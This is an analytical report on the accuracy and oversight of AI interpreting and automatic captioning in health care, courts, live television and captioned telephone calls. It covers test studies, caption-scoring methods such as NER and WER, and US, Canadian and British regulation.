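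US health law is stricter than either document. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires health providers that receive federal money to offer qualified interpreters. As Haynes (2026) explains in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, the Department of Health and Human Services has said AI cannot replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related conversations. Providers have more room to use AI in administrative conversations.

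The federal definition of machine translation covers only text, and the lawyer Deeana Jang told Haynes that the rules do not define a "critical" conversation. AI interpreting is already in use despite these gaps. The start-up No Barrier reports that more than 150 sites in 12 states use its interpreting system, and Haynes found that customers of another start-up, Opalite Health, use its tools in clinical discussions.

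Court rules are written for human interpreters. In cases brought by the federal government, the Court Interpreters Act requires judges to use a certified interpreter, or an otherwise qualified one if no certified interpreter is reasonably available. Rule 604 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an interpreter to be qualified and to give an oath or affirmation to make a true translation. An app probably could not meet these requirements for testimony, though a clerk might use one at the front desk. For trials, the task force suggests instead using AI to cross-check important parts of a human's interpretation.

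### What the newest tests found

Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took 14 passages of doctors' speech, averaging 79 words, from recordings of real outpatient visits. An investigator read each passage into Google Translate on an iPhone, and trained interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the original English then translated all the output back into English. A clinician who did not know which versions came from the app judged whether the errors were clinically significant. The table gives the number of passages, out of 14, with a clinically significant error.

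| Language | Google Translate | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Total (of 84) | 28 | 4 |

The app made clinically significant errors in a third of the passages, and the interpreters in about one in twenty. In one such error, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning." A patient who heard the second version might skip the medicine on days they needed it, and the sentence would not sound strange to them.

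The passages were long, and a doctor who spoke in shorter turns might get better results. But the test used one person reading aloud, which is easier to interpret than a real consultation. The translators who produced the English versions may have added errors to both columns. Google Translate is a general tool, so the figures do not apply to every product.

Purpose-built systems seem to do better, at least in Spanish. Singh and colleagues compared the app LingualAI with certified interpreters, using three scripted ear, nose and throat consultations with 33 lines of dialogue. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings on five-point scales without being told which was which. The app averaged 4.70 for conveying the meaning and 3.72 for fluency, while the interpreters averaged 4.82 and 4.86.

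The researchers set the threshold in advance: the app would count as "non-inferior" if it was reliably within 0.30 points of the interpreters. It met that standard for meaning and terminology, but an average score can hide a dangerous error. If the app had translated 32 lines perfectly and scored 1 instead of 5 on the line with the dose, its average would have fallen by only about 0.12 points. The researchers were also testing their own product, and the raters agreed with each other only modestly.

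LingualAI's main weakness was its stilted voice, which may protect patients a little by reminding them that they are listening to a machine. Better speech synthesis would remove that reminder without making the translation more accurate.

Results from other tests vary. Hlavac describes a World Health Organization test in which the interpretation team ran past speeches through the AI system Wordly in six languages. Only one of the 90 interpretations scored above the pass mark of 75 percent, and the delay reached 32 seconds, compared with less than 5 for human interpreters. Conference speeches are full of names and technical terms, so they are probably harder to interpret than a routine check-up. By contrast, Haynes reports in a table of vendors that Opalite had better translation quality than certified interpreters in a peer-reviewed study with Johns Hopkins Medicine.

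Patients' opinions cannot show whether an AI interpreter is accurate. Specialist Language Courses describes a study at Mass General Brigham in which 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients tried a human interpreter on video and an AI system in simulated consultations. According to Jeenie, an interpreting company, patients liked the AI's speed and privacy but worried about dialect, and the researchers concluded that patients probably do not see it as a replacement for human interpreters. *NEJM Catalyst Study Validates No Barrier's Hybrid AI-Human Model* (Pennic, 2026) presents the study as support for the company whose system was tested. But these patients could judge only how the conversation felt, because they could not compare the two languages.

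### Asking the patient to say it back

*Teach-back* is a proxy check in which a doctor asks the patient to explain in their own words what they will do. Feinberg and colleagues recommend it even with human interpreters, though they did not test it.

Teach-back would probably catch the headache error. The patient would say she takes the pill on mornings when her head does not hurt, and the doctor would realize something was wrong. Teach-back can also reveal an omission if the doctor asks about each instruction separately. LingualAI takes an average of 9.7 seconds per message, so a question and an answer would add about 20 seconds of waiting.

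However, the same app translates the patient's answer, which can hide an error. Suppose a doctor says, "Call me if you feel dizzy," and the app translates "dizzy" as "mareado", which the patient takes in its other sense, nauseated. If he merely repeats the instruction, the app will turn "mareado" back into "dizzy" and the doctor will miss the misunderstanding. If he says he will call when he feels he is going to vomit, the doctor will notice it. Repeating an instruction word for word (*read-back*) is therefore a much weaker check than explaining it in one's own words (teach-back), although read-back works well for numbers.

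Translations from patient to doctor are harder to check than those from doctor to patient. Lopez Vera describes a patient who uses an idiom for tightness in the chest, which the software translates as "discomfort" instead of "pressure". If the doctor reads this back and asks, "You have some discomfort in your chest?", the patient will probably say yes, because it is true. An open question, such as "What does the feeling stop you from doing?", gives the doctor a better chance of learning how serious it is.

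The app can also mistranslate a correct answer, and the doctor will then correct a patient who had understood. Even so, teach-back needs no equipment and no second bilingual person, so it is worth using for doses and warning signs. It suits clinics better than courts, where a witness who rephrases an answer has given new testimony. *Ouvia* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing translation software. A model writes questions and answers about the important details of an English passage, and a human evaluator uses them to help judge whether the Portuguese translation has preserved those details.

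### Keeping an interpreter on standby

Singh and colleagues propose that the app handle routine talk while a certified interpreter supervises. The interpreter would take over for major decisions, emotional conversations, ambiguous terms or low-confidence output, or whenever a user asked. LanguageLine, a large interpreting company, already sells automated interpreting that can hand over to a human interpreter.

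An interpreter who listens to the conversation in both languages can catch the software's errors, even when the software is confident. An on-call interpreter joins only when a user asks for help or the software reports low confidence. Users won't ask for help with an error they don't notice, and the software won't flag a wrong translation that it rates with high confidence. "Human backup" in a sales brochure could mean either arrangement, so a hospital should ask which one it is buying.

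AUSIT also distinguishes between an interpreter who can intervene during the conversation and one who corrects it later. A later correction is fine for an appointment time but much less useful for consent to surgery, because the patient may already have signed.

Continuous listening would cost about as much as ordinary interpreting unless one interpreter supervised several conversations at once, which would make them miss parts of each. Even trained listeners overlook errors when following a single speaker. Singh and colleagues did not test their proposal, so nobody knows what share of errors the interpreter would catch.

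### Signing avatars

A signing avatar is an animated figure that turns speech or text into sign language. When a hospital uses one with a deaf patient, the hearing doctor cannot read the signing and the patient cannot hear the speech. The same division exists with Spanish, but using an avatar removes most of the partial checks. The doctor has no printed word or digit to recognise, and a puzzled patient cannot reply through the avatar.

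Hlavac found that AI tools for sign language interpreting worked only from speech to sign, and that none existed for Australia's Auslan. Without software that can interpret signing, a doctor cannot use teach-back to check a signing patient's understanding unless a human interpreter is present or the patient writes the answer down.

Sign language grammar is also hard to get right. In American Sign Language, raised eyebrows turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. Without them, "Are you taking the tablets?" could look like "You are taking the tablets." Hlavac reports that avatars from one company, Sign-Speak, appeared to follow English word order and use extra signs in place of facial grammar. Another company, Signapse, warned that its tool's output was "not suitable for formal, legal, or official use".

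A deaf patient who reads English well can compare the signing with captions. But if both come from the same speech recogniser, a misheard "fifty" will appear in both. Many deaf people also find fast captions difficult, because English is not their preferred language. CoSET (2024), which includes Deaf organisations and universities, wants technology to give signers functionally equivalent access. By that standard, an avatar that cannot understand a reply falls short of an interpreter because, like a public announcement, it communicates in only one direction.

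### Better than a qualified interpreter, or better than nothing?

In a viewpoint article, Lopez Vera worries that hospitals will accept AI as a routine substitute for qualified interpreters, which would make a lower standard of care normal for some patients. Lopez Vera deliberately sets aside whether AI is better than no interpreter at all. The argument is about budgets as well as accuracy, since interpreters are often missing because nobody paid for enough of them. A hospital that compares an app with no interpreter will nearly always be pleased with the app, and will have less reason to hire anyone.

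People who compare AI with having no interpreter can point to patients who need help immediately. Contra Costa Health in California has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities. Staff told Haynes that emergency and labour patients had arrived speaking languages that even LanguageLine could not cover. Singh and colleagues argue that an app has a role when proceeding without language support could compromise care.

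In the task force's survey of 2,543 people, only 8 percent agreed that a machine interpreter was better than none. This result is not decisive, because one question in the survey had responses from just 243 end users, while others had as many as 1,819 from people who request or provide interpreting. Some of these people have jobs at stake, and they also know more than most about what can go wrong.

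A nurse deciding whether to open an interpreting app at three in the morning should compare it with whatever else is available at that moment. A hospital deciding whether to renew its interpreters' contracts should compare the app with those interpreters, not with what the nurse had available that night.

One advantage of having no interpreter is that everyone knows they have not understood each other. The doctor may use gestures, postpone what can wait and keep looking for help. With a fluent translation app, the doctor may stop looking too early because the doctor and patient seem to understand each other.

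The answer also depends on the language. In the study by Feinberg and colleagues, Google Translate made clinically significant errors in 4 of 28 passages in Spanish and Vietnamese, but in 24 of 56 in the four less common languages. Hospitals struggle most to find interpreters for less common languages, so the app is most likely to be the only option for the languages it translated least reliably. Qualified interpreters vary too. The Amharic interpreter, a local interpreter who had completed a four-week course, made clinically significant errors in 3 passages, compared with the app's 4.

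## Live television captions and the scores used to judge them

A deaf viewer who doubts a caption on the evening news has nobody to ask, whereas someone on a captioned telephone call can ask the caller to repeat a sentence. But broadcasts are public and easy to record, so anyone who can hear can later transcribe what the presenter said and compare it with the captions. Caption standards depend on this comparison.

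Live captions are produced by stenographers, who type on a phonetic shorthand keyboard; by "respeakers", who repeat what they hear into speech recognition software; or by software alone. Fully automatic captioning is taking over. *Fit for What Purpose* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) reports that AI-Media, a leading captioning company, made most of its live captions with respeakers until 2023 and now makes an estimated 80 percent automatically.

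Human captioners and software tend to make different mistakes. Human captioners who fall behind a fast speaker condense or drop sentences. Software keeps nearly every word but misplaces full stops and confuses one speaker with another. Human captioners also have instructions to promptly correct errors that distort the meaning, while fully automatic captions have nobody to do that.

### The rules in the United States, Canada and Britain

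The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, has four criteria for captions: accuracy, timing, completeness and placement. The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Closed captioning of televised video programming*, defines them. Accurate captions match the spoken words in order, with correct spelling and numbers, and identify speakers and sounds that viewers cannot see. Captions should appear when the speech does, at a readable speed, and run for the whole programme. They should not cover faces or text on the screen.

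None of the criteria has a pass mark. The FCC called its standards "non-quantitative" when it adopted them in *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014). For live programmes, it considers case by case how far caption errors kept viewers from following the programme. The rule also lists best practices for captioning companies. These include a formula for accuracy (7,000 words with 70 errors is 99 percent) but let each company choose its own minimum.

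Enforcement starts mainly with complaints. A viewer has 60 days to submit a written complaint with the channel, the date and time, and a detailed description of the problem. Viewers can report frozen captions, gibberish or a long delay, but they won't report a false sentence that reads well. Under the best practices, broadcasters monitor whether captions are present and spot-check quality after the FCC notifies them of a pattern of complaints. Captioning companies should also audit samples of their own work, but the rule does not require them to publish the results.

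An FCC order of August 2026, also called *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026), changes who has to certify that captions comply. Once the new rules take effect, suppliers of programmes to a cable network or local access channel will not have to file certificates if the network or channel files one covering everything it shows. The order does not change the duties on caption quality.

From 2012 the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) required 95 percent of the words in live English captions to match the soundtrack. Broadcasters checked 265 programmes, and only 19 percent passed. The broadcasters objected that captioners lost marks for sensible editing. The *Live Captioning Research Project Final Report* (2024) from CAD-ASC, Canada's national association of the deaf, also calls the old method "ineffective and unworkable".

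CRTC's *English-language closed captioning mandatory quality standards relating to the accuracy rate* (2019) sets the current standard. Since March 2020, live English captions have had to score at least 98 on the NER scale, which gives more weight to worse errors. The average delay over a programme may not exceed six seconds. French captions have separate rules, with a target of 85 percent for live programmes, according to CRTC's *TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*.

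Each Canadian broadcaster has to score the captions on two programmes a month, and evaluators mark ten minutes of each. The broadcaster picks the programmes, including one news programme if it has any. A captioning company asked for random selection, so that broadcasters could not submit their best work, but the CRTC replied that nobody had reported problems with the existing approach. This is weak reassurance, because viewers cannot know how the other programmes would have scored.

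The *Guidelines on Providing TV and On Demand Access Services* from Ofcom, the British regulator, focus on the outcome for audiences and let broadcasters choose the technology. Subtitles count towards a channel's legal quota only if they are good enough. Ofcom also had broadcasters measure their live subtitles between 2013 and 2015, and the average NER score for 78,000 captions was 98.4.

Both countries are extending their rules to streaming. The CRTC has given streaming services a year to caption their original live programmes and until 2031 to caption their whole catalogues, as Hathout reports in *CRTC mandates closed captioning targets on streamers*. Ofcom consulted until 7 August 2026 on its draft *Tier 1 Accessibility Code* (2026). The draft covers the most-used services, which would report every year on the accuracy, timing and readability of their subtitles.

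### Three ways to score a caption

Suppose a newsreader says, "The water is not safe to drink," in a 200-word report on a burst pipe. One set of captions makes a single error, changing "not" to "now." A second set gets this sentence right but misspells four people's names, such as "Deniss" for "Dennis." Viewers would notice the misspellings and understand the names anyway. The error in the first set could make someone ill, and a viewer who cannot hear has no reason to suspect it.

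*Word error rate (WER)* counts every word error equally. Someone first prepares a correct transcript. A program removes the punctuation and the labels for speakers and sounds, lines up the two texts, and counts the substituted, missing and added words:

WER = (substituted + missing + added words) / words spoken × 100

The captions with the false statement have a WER of 1/200, or 0.5 percent. Those with the misspelled names have a WER of 4/200, or 2 percent, which makes them look four times worse.

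*ACE2*, the second version of Automated Caption Evaluation, weights each error by its likely effect on deaf and hard-of-hearing readers. A language model estimates from the context how important the affected word is, so leaving out "the" usually adds less to the score than leaving out a key noun. If the captions substitute another word, the score also depends on how much the two words differ in meaning. The program scores each sentence and averages the results. A score of zero means no errors, and a bad transcript can score above 1.

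In principle, ACE2 should penalise "now" more than "Deniss", provided the model gives enough weight to a three-letter word. But averaging can hide a single bad sentence, as it can in the ratings of LingualAI.

*NER* relies on trained people to judge how serious each error is. The formula is:

NER = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions, E is the total deduction for *edition* errors, such as leaving something out, and R is the total deduction for *recognition* errors, such as a misheard word. Romero-Fresco, who developed the model with Juan Martínez, deducts 0.25 for a minor error, which does not affect comprehension; 0.5 for a standard error, which confuses viewers or loses information; and 1 for a serious error, which gives viewers false but believable information.

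The false statement about the water is a serious error, so the first captions score (200 − 1) / 200 × 100 = 99.5. The four misspellings count as 0.25 each, so the second captions also score 99.5. Unlike WER, NER does not rank the dangerous captions higher, but it still fails to rank them lower.

Canadian evaluators use the same weights but more specific error types. The last example in this table is invented, and the others follow the CRTC's scoring guide.

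| Deduction | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct edition | Leaving out "you know" |
| 0.25 | Omission of detail | Leaving out "this morning" from a report of a fire |
| 0.25 | Benign error | "Deniss" for "Dennis" |
| 0.5 | Omission of main meaning | Leaving out the statement that a fire started |
| 0.5 | Nonsense error | "DDNnn" for "Dennis" |
| 1 | False information error | "now safe" for "not safe" |

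The evaluator starts with transcripts of the speech and captions from the same ten minutes and divides them into units of meaning. Wherever they differ, the evaluator first asks whether the caption still gives the full meaning without interrupting the reader. If it doesn't, the evaluator then asks whether it gives clear but false information. The evaluator considers lost meaning and distracting misspellings last.

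The guide defines a false information error as one where the viewer "cannot tell that the meaning is false". These silent errors get the heaviest deduction. But evaluators must ignore how important the subject is, because they cannot know what matters to each viewer. Naming the wrong goalscorer therefore gets the same deduction as reversing a warning about drinking water. Omitting the warning gets half that deduction, although the guide acknowledges that viewers may not notice the omission either.

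WER and NER differ most when captions leave things out. If a captioner drops a 12-word sentence, WER counts 12 errors, while NER deducts 0.5 for the loss, or nothing if the sentence added no meaning.

NER's reliance on judgment makes it slower and less consistent. When a Canadian working group first tried it, evaluators with three hours of training gave inconsistent scores. Fuller training and certification improved consistency, and the CRTC now requires certified evaluators. A separate Canadian project set out to train deaf and hard-of-hearing people as evaluators. They can compare the captions with a correct transcript themselves, but they still depend on whoever listened to the programme and wrote the transcript.

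### What a pass mark of 98 allows

At 150 captioned words a minute, a score of 98 allows deductions of 3 points a minute (2 percent of 150), enough for 12 minor errors, 6 standard errors or 3 serious ones. A ten-minute sample could contain 30 false statements and still pass.

In earlier studies of real captions, about 60 percent of errors were minor, 35 percent standard and 5 percent serious, according to Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen. The average deduction per error is then 0.375 points, so captions that scored exactly 98 would have about eight errors a minute. One in twenty of those errors would be serious, which means one false statement every two and a half minutes.

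One captioning company asked the CRTC to raise the pass mark to 99. That would halve the total deduction allowed, but captioners could meet it by fixing punctuation and leaving false statements uncorrected. A separate limit on serious errors would address false statements more directly and would need little extra work, because evaluators already classify every error.

### The Lexi certification

Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen tested Lexi, AI-Media's automatic captioning system, using LiRICS, a certification previously only for human captioners. LiRICS uses recorded lessons, talks and interviews at three levels of difficulty. For each language, the researchers added a fast podcast with several speakers. An evaluator scored each set of captions with NER, and a reviewer checked the result.

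Lexi averaged 99.03 in English and 98.77 in Spanish when the evaluators ignored mistakes about who was speaking. With those mistakes included, it averaged 98.56 and 98.26. The English captions passed all three levels, while the Spanish ones passed the first two and failed the third with 97.18. Human captioners in a recent North American study averaged between 98.9 and 99.4.

Conversations were the hardest material. The English podcast scored only 97.37 before the evaluators counted mistakes about who was speaking, and 95.3 afterwards. A primary school science lesson fell from 99.01, a comfortable pass, to 97.9, a narrow fail. The researchers classed most of these mistakes as minor but acknowledge they could have marked many of them more harshly. Canada's guide treats such a mistake as false information if it makes someone appear to say something they disagree with. In a televised debate,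 for example, captions could attribute one candidate's policy to the other.

Excluding mistakes about speakers, 89.2 percent of Lexi's errors in the English captions were minor, 10 percent were standard and 0.8 percent were serious. Punctuation caused 65 percent of these errors. The errors were milder overall than in the earlier studies, which suggests that false statements were rare. But the average score is a poor measure of how rare, because at these proportions serious errors account for only about 3 percent of the points Lexi lost. Twice as many serious errors would have lowered its English average from 99.03 to about 99.00.

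The results may not carry over to live television, because the clips included no news bulletins or sport. Romero-Fresco also leads the research group that runs the certification. Independent evaluators could check the scores by marking the same captions again, which would be worthwhile because the measure depends so much on judgment.

### How viewers' ratings compare with the scores

For years, regulators adopted NER without knowing whether deaf viewers would agree with its scores. *Are Caption Metrics Broken* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026) presented the first direct comparison of NER scores with deaf viewers' judgments. All but one of the researchers are deaf or hard of hearing.

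The researchers recorded 70 clips of live US television, covering news, finance, sport, talk shows and competitions, and made four versions of each. Two versions had the channel's broadcast captions, one with the original delay and one with the captions synchronized to the speech. The other two had automatic captions from AppTek, a company that supplies US broadcasters, one synchronized and one about two seconds late.

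The 216 participants were adults who regularly used captions. Each watched 16 clips, four in each version, and 86 of them repeated the survey with new clips, making 4,832 rated viewings in total. After each clip, they rated the quality of the captions from 1 to 7, and then how much of the content they had understood. The table gives the average ratings.

| Captions | Quality | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
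| Broadcast, matched to speech | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Broadcast, original delay | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic, matched to speech | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Automatic, two-second delay | 4.81 | 5.49 |

When the captions had no delay, viewers rated the two kinds almost equally. The researchers could not find out how the channels had made their captions. People probably made most of them, but some may also have been automatic, so the comparison was not strictly between people and software.

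To score the captions, the researchers obtained a correct transcript of every clip, and two certified NER evaluators checked it against the recording. Only 11 of the 70 sets of broadcast captions and 4 of the 70 automatic sets reached an NER score of 98. Seven of the 11 broadcast sets were for news clips. None of the 13 sports clips reached 98 with either kind of caption.

The next table shows the average scores and how closely they matched viewers' quality ratings when there was no delay. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no match. The correlations for WER and ACE2 are negative because higher scores on those measures mean worse captions.

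| Measure | Broadcast: average score | Broadcast: correlation | Automatic: average score | Automatic: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 33.8% | −0.687 | 17.2% | −0.390 |
| ACE2 | 0.67 | −0.631 | 0.52 | −0.291 |
| NER | 95.28 | 0.647 | 94.34 | 0.383 |

All three scores tracked viewers' opinions of broadcast captions fairly well. Based on the squared correlation, about 42 percent of the variation in viewers' ratings goes along with NER scores for broadcast captions, but only 15 percent does for automatic ones. NER also did no better than WER, which a computer can calculate in seconds once it has a transcript.

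The automatic captions scored much better on WER and the broadcast captions scored slightly better on NER, while viewers saw little difference between them. In one news clip, both kinds of captions had a WER of about 27 percent, but the broadcast captions had an NER score of 98.85 and the automatic ones 93.07. A regulator that set a pass mark on either scale would partly be choosing which technology to favour. Thompson and colleagues conclude that none of the three measures is neutral between technologies.

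The correlations may be weak because evaluators penalised things viewers did not much mind. Many of the deductions for automatic captions were for missing speaker labels, wrong punctuation and missing descriptions of sounds. A correlation also tends to shrink when the scores vary little. The automatic captions varied less in WER but slightly more in NER, so this does not explain the drop for NER. Viewers may also have missed some of the errors that evaluators found.

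### Delay

The original broadcast captions were about 8.5 seconds late on average, which puts them about 21 words behind a speaker talking at 150 words a minute. Delay lowered their quality rating by 1.43 points, although the text was almost identical in both versions. None of the three scores measures delay, so a regulator that looked only at accuracy would have missed the biggest difference in the study.

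Ratings dropped more when delays were longer, but even the two-second delay lowered ratings of the automatic captions by 0.39 points. Hard-of-hearing participants minded delays most, and rated delayed broadcast captions about two points lower than the same captions shown on time. Many of them listen while they read, and late captions do not match what they are hearing.

Delay also removes some of the viewer's proxy checks. A viewer can compare on-time captions with a speaker's lips, a graphic or the crowd's reaction, but when captions are eight seconds late, the picture may already show a different story. One participant described seeing people cheer and not knowing why, then losing track of the programme while trying to find out.

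Thompson and colleagues argue that reducing delay is easier than raising accuracy. This is probably right where the delay comes from broadcasting equipment, but part of the delay is the time a human captioner needs to listen, type and correct. Some participants said they would accept more errors to get captions on time. But they experience every second of delay and see only some of the errors, so they may be underestimating how much accuracy they would give up.

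### What viewers can and cannot judge

There is a good case for treating viewers' ratings as the final test, because captions exist for the people who read them. CAD-ASC found a lack of substantive research into what viewers think. Only they can say whether the text moves too fast, covers the on-screen score or spoils their enjoyment of a match. Thompson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which viewers found problems even with highly accurate captions, and no accuracy score would have revealed those problems.

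Viewers watching with the sound off can't tell whether captions match the soundtrack. If a presenter says the water is not safe to drink and the caption says it is now safe, these viewers see a correctly spelled sentence at the right moment. They could reasonably give it 7 for quality and 7 for understanding. The understanding rating doesn't catch the error because it records how much people felt they had understood. The researchers point out that this differs from testing comprehension with a quiz.

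Broadcast captions often lost whole passages, which viewers may notice when a presenter's lips move and no new text appears. This may be why ratings followed the scores more closely for broadcast captions. But a viewer who notices that something is wrong may not know what the error is. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment by Kadoma and colleagues (2026) in which subtitle errors lowered people's ratings of the speaker and the content, so viewers may blame a speaker for the captioner's mistakes.

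The study cannot rule out that viewers gave high ratings to fluent, false captions, because it did not compare ratings of captions containing false statements with ratings of captions containing only visible errors. When asked about their habits, 57 percent of participants said they used audio with captions, including 27.8 percent who always had it on, and 13 percent of participants identified as hearing. Some of these people could check the captions against at least part of the speech, while other participants could not hear it at all. The published correlations combine everyone's ratings.

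Hard-of-hearing and hearing participants preferred automatic captions more strongly than deaf participants did. If undetected errors were inflating the ratings of automatic captions, deaf participants should have had the stronger preference, so this result seems to count against that worry. But the hard-of-hearing and hearing participants also disliked delay more, and the broadcast captions had much longer delays, which could explain the difference.

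The weak correlation for automatic captions is therefore hard to interpret. If viewers noticed the errors and did not mind them, the scoring systems need to change. If viewers missed the errors, the evaluators were right to count them, and adjusting the scores to match viewers' ratings would make NER worse at catching silent errors.

Researchers could find out by changing single words in accurate captions, such as "not" to "now", and asking people to rate the clips with the sound off. They would then reveal the correct transcript and ask again. An easier first step would be to check whether people who never use audio gave lower ratings to clips with false information errors. The public dataset has each person's ratings but leaves out hearing status and audio use, because those details could identify people in a small community. Researchers can apply to Thompson and colleagues for access to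 the omitted details.

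## Automatic captions on telephone calls

A telephone call is private, unlike a television broadcast, and US rules prohibit captioning companies from keeping a record of what was said after the call ends.

The Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service (IP CTS) is for people who can speak but have difficulty hearing on the telephone. They speak directly to the other person, listen to what they can of the reply, and read captions of it on a screen. Some need the captions only for an occasional name or number, while others depend on them for nearly everything. The other person does not see the captions.

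Most users are older people, according to the FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024). They pay no more than they would for an ordinary call. Telephone companies pay a percentage of their revenue into a national fund, which pays captioning companies for each minute of captioned conversation.

Before 2020, captions on telephone calls usually came from an assistant who listened to the other speaker and repeated the words into speech recognition software. The FCC's *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018) allowed software to produce the captions without an assistant. Fully automatic captions made up about 15 percent of captioned minutes in mid-2021 and 85 percent by December 2023. On calls with fully automatic captions, nobody both hears all of the speech and sees the captions.

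### What is left after the call

Section 64.604(a)(2)(i) of Title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) prohibits relay providers and their assistants from "keeping records of the content of any conversation" beyond the duration of a call, even if state or local law conflicts with it. Assistants who help people with speech disabilities have a limited exception. The regulation's next paragraph requires assistants to relay conversations word for word unless the user asks for a summary, but once a call is over there is no record to show whether they did.

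CapTel, a captioned telephone service, tells customers that they cannot get a transcript from it and that it never uses their calls for training. Companies have good reason to delete call content, because keeping it can lead to penalties. The FCC's *In the Matter of CaptionCall, LLC* (2024) describes a settlement over retained call content and other violations, including billing for ineligible minutes. CaptionCall agreed to repay $12 million to the fund and pay a $5 million penalty. Software errors had caused it to keep the content, and the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed it.

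The rule restricts companies and assistants, not users, so users could save the captions. But without a recording of the speech, a saved caption is no easier to check than a court transcript that contains only the interpreter's English. Users could also record the call, but some states require the other person's consent.

Suppose a clinic calls a man to say that his heart scan is on the 13th, but the caption shows the 30th. He writes down the 30th, and when he arrives that day, the clinic tells him he has missed the appointment. He has no way to find out whether the receptionist said the wrong date, the software transcribed it wrongly, or he miscopied the caption.

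He could have caught the error during the call by reading the date back. This works better than with an interpreting app, because the receptionist hears his voice directly, not through the software. Saying "three zero" would be safest, since "thirtieth" sounds so much like "thirteenth". Her correction would still reach him as a caption, and the software might get the date wrong again, but if the caption read "No, the 30th", he would at least know from the "No" that something was wrong. Reading back catches only errors in the details he thinks to repeat.

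### Certification and test calls

A company needs FCC certification before the fund will pay it. It has to explain how it will meet each minimum standard, report every year and usually apply again after five years. One standard requires it to answer 85 percent of calls within ten seconds. There is no minimum accuracy score, so certification does not guarantee that captions are correct.

The certification process also does not always attract much outside scrutiny. Global Caption has had conditional certification to caption calls in prisons and jails since January 2024. When the company applied to serve everyone eligible, the FCC asked for public comments and received none, according to the agency's *Extension of Conditional Certification of Global Caption, Inc* (2026). The FCC has extended the existing certification to June 2027 while it considers the application.

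Test calls provide more direct evidence. A tester plays a recorded conversation through the service and compares the captions with a correct transcript. The FCC's National Testing Lab measures accuracy and delay this way. According to the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), the lab's results generally show that automatic captions match or beat the combined results of captioning companies on "speed or accuracy". That summary gives no scores, and the "or" leaves open whether the fastest captions were also accurate.

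The most detailed design for such tests is in MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024). MITRE, which does research for the US government, brought together consumer groups, captioning companies and academics. They recommended natural conversations instead of scripts, with a mix of topics, accents and background noise similar to that of real calls. Emergency calls would appear more often than in real life because errors in them matter more. The speakers would include elderly people, children under eight and people with deaf accents.

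The recordings would stay secret while in use, so that companies could not prepare for them, and become public once testers retired them. The testers would be independent of the companies, and a separate body would settle disputes about scores.

To measure delay, testers would choose at least 20 words in each call that is long enough and time the gap between hearing each word on the user's phone and seeing it on the screen. Timing stops when the first caption for the word appears, even if it is wrong. A company could therefore score well on delay by displaying quick guesses and correcting them later, which is one reason to publish delay and accuracy together.

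The group recommended measuring accuracy by word error rate, even though it does not reflect how serious an error is. In MITRE's example, "I am not allergic to penicillin", leaving out "am" or "not" gives the same error rate of 17 percent, but only leaving out "not" could kill someone. A telephone number counts as one word, so a wrong digit in a 500-word call adds 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

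The group also discussed VIME, a system that sorts errors into visible, invisible, minor and essential. An invisible error changes the meaning but leaves a grammatical sentence that fits the conversation. An essential error is a believable but incorrect detail, such as a time, price or address. Both are silent errors. VIME would suit telephone calls better than word error rate, but it has no agreed weights and someone has to classify every error.

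Testers also need to know what real calls are like, but MITRE notes that privacy rules severely limit the analysis needed to find out. If an accent is common on real calls but missing from the tests, a company could score well and still serve many customers badly.

### What complaints miss

States and relay companies must log complaints and send the FCC yearly totals. As with television captions, people can complain only about problems they notice. The man who missed his scan would probably not complain to the captioning company, because he has no particular reason to blame it. If he did complain, he could not supply the wrong caption or the receptionist's words as evidence.

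In a hypothetical example, a company captions 1,000 calls. Thirty have a garbled passage and another thirty have a fluent but false detail. If one in ten users who see garbled captions complains, the company receives three complaints. A software update then replaces the garbled words in 20 of those calls with plausible but false guesses. There are still 60 calls with errors, but the company now receives only one complaint. Judged by complaints, the service has improved, although more users now believe something false.

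Companies' own reports may have a similar gap. The minutes that CaptionCall reported as ineligible for payment included minutes from calls with unreadable captions. A company can detect unreadable captions without knowing what anyone said, but it cannot detect a wrong date in a caption that way.

### The accuracy standard that the FCC proposed

After the 2018 ruling, the Clear2Connect Coalition (2019) urged the FCC not to certify fully automatic services until it had quality standards. The coalition warned that these services could harm service quality and privacy, and that the software might recognise some voices better than others. The FCC still began certifying automatic services in 2020.

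The FCC proposed standards later that year in a notice, *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021). The draft rule left the maximum average delay and the maximum word error rate blank, as "[X.X] seconds" and "[XX.X%]", and the FCC asked the public what the numbers should be. It had evidence that automatic captions could appear within one or two seconds on average, but it had not decided what error rate to allow.

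Section 64.604 still lacks the numerical standards that the draft would have put in paragraph (a)(4), which the eCFR still marked as "[Reserved]" in June 2026. MITRE's group finished its report in 2024 and recommended more research before anyone set thresholds.

Consumer groups want binding standards because users cannot judge accuracy for themselves. The FCC Disability Advisory Committee has said that the need for minimum standards grows with the number of users. Without a minimum score, a company could cut costs in ways that cause more errors that users don't notice, and it would lose few customers.

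Some captioning companies have asked the FCC to count only "major errors", which significantly change, obscure or reverse the meaning. This would deal with the penicillin problem, but the FCC pointed out that it would cost more and lead to disputes about which errors are major. Companies have also been wary of publicity. In MITRE's group, one proposal on sharing research exempted confidential details of companies' performance, and all four members who supported it worked for captioning companies.

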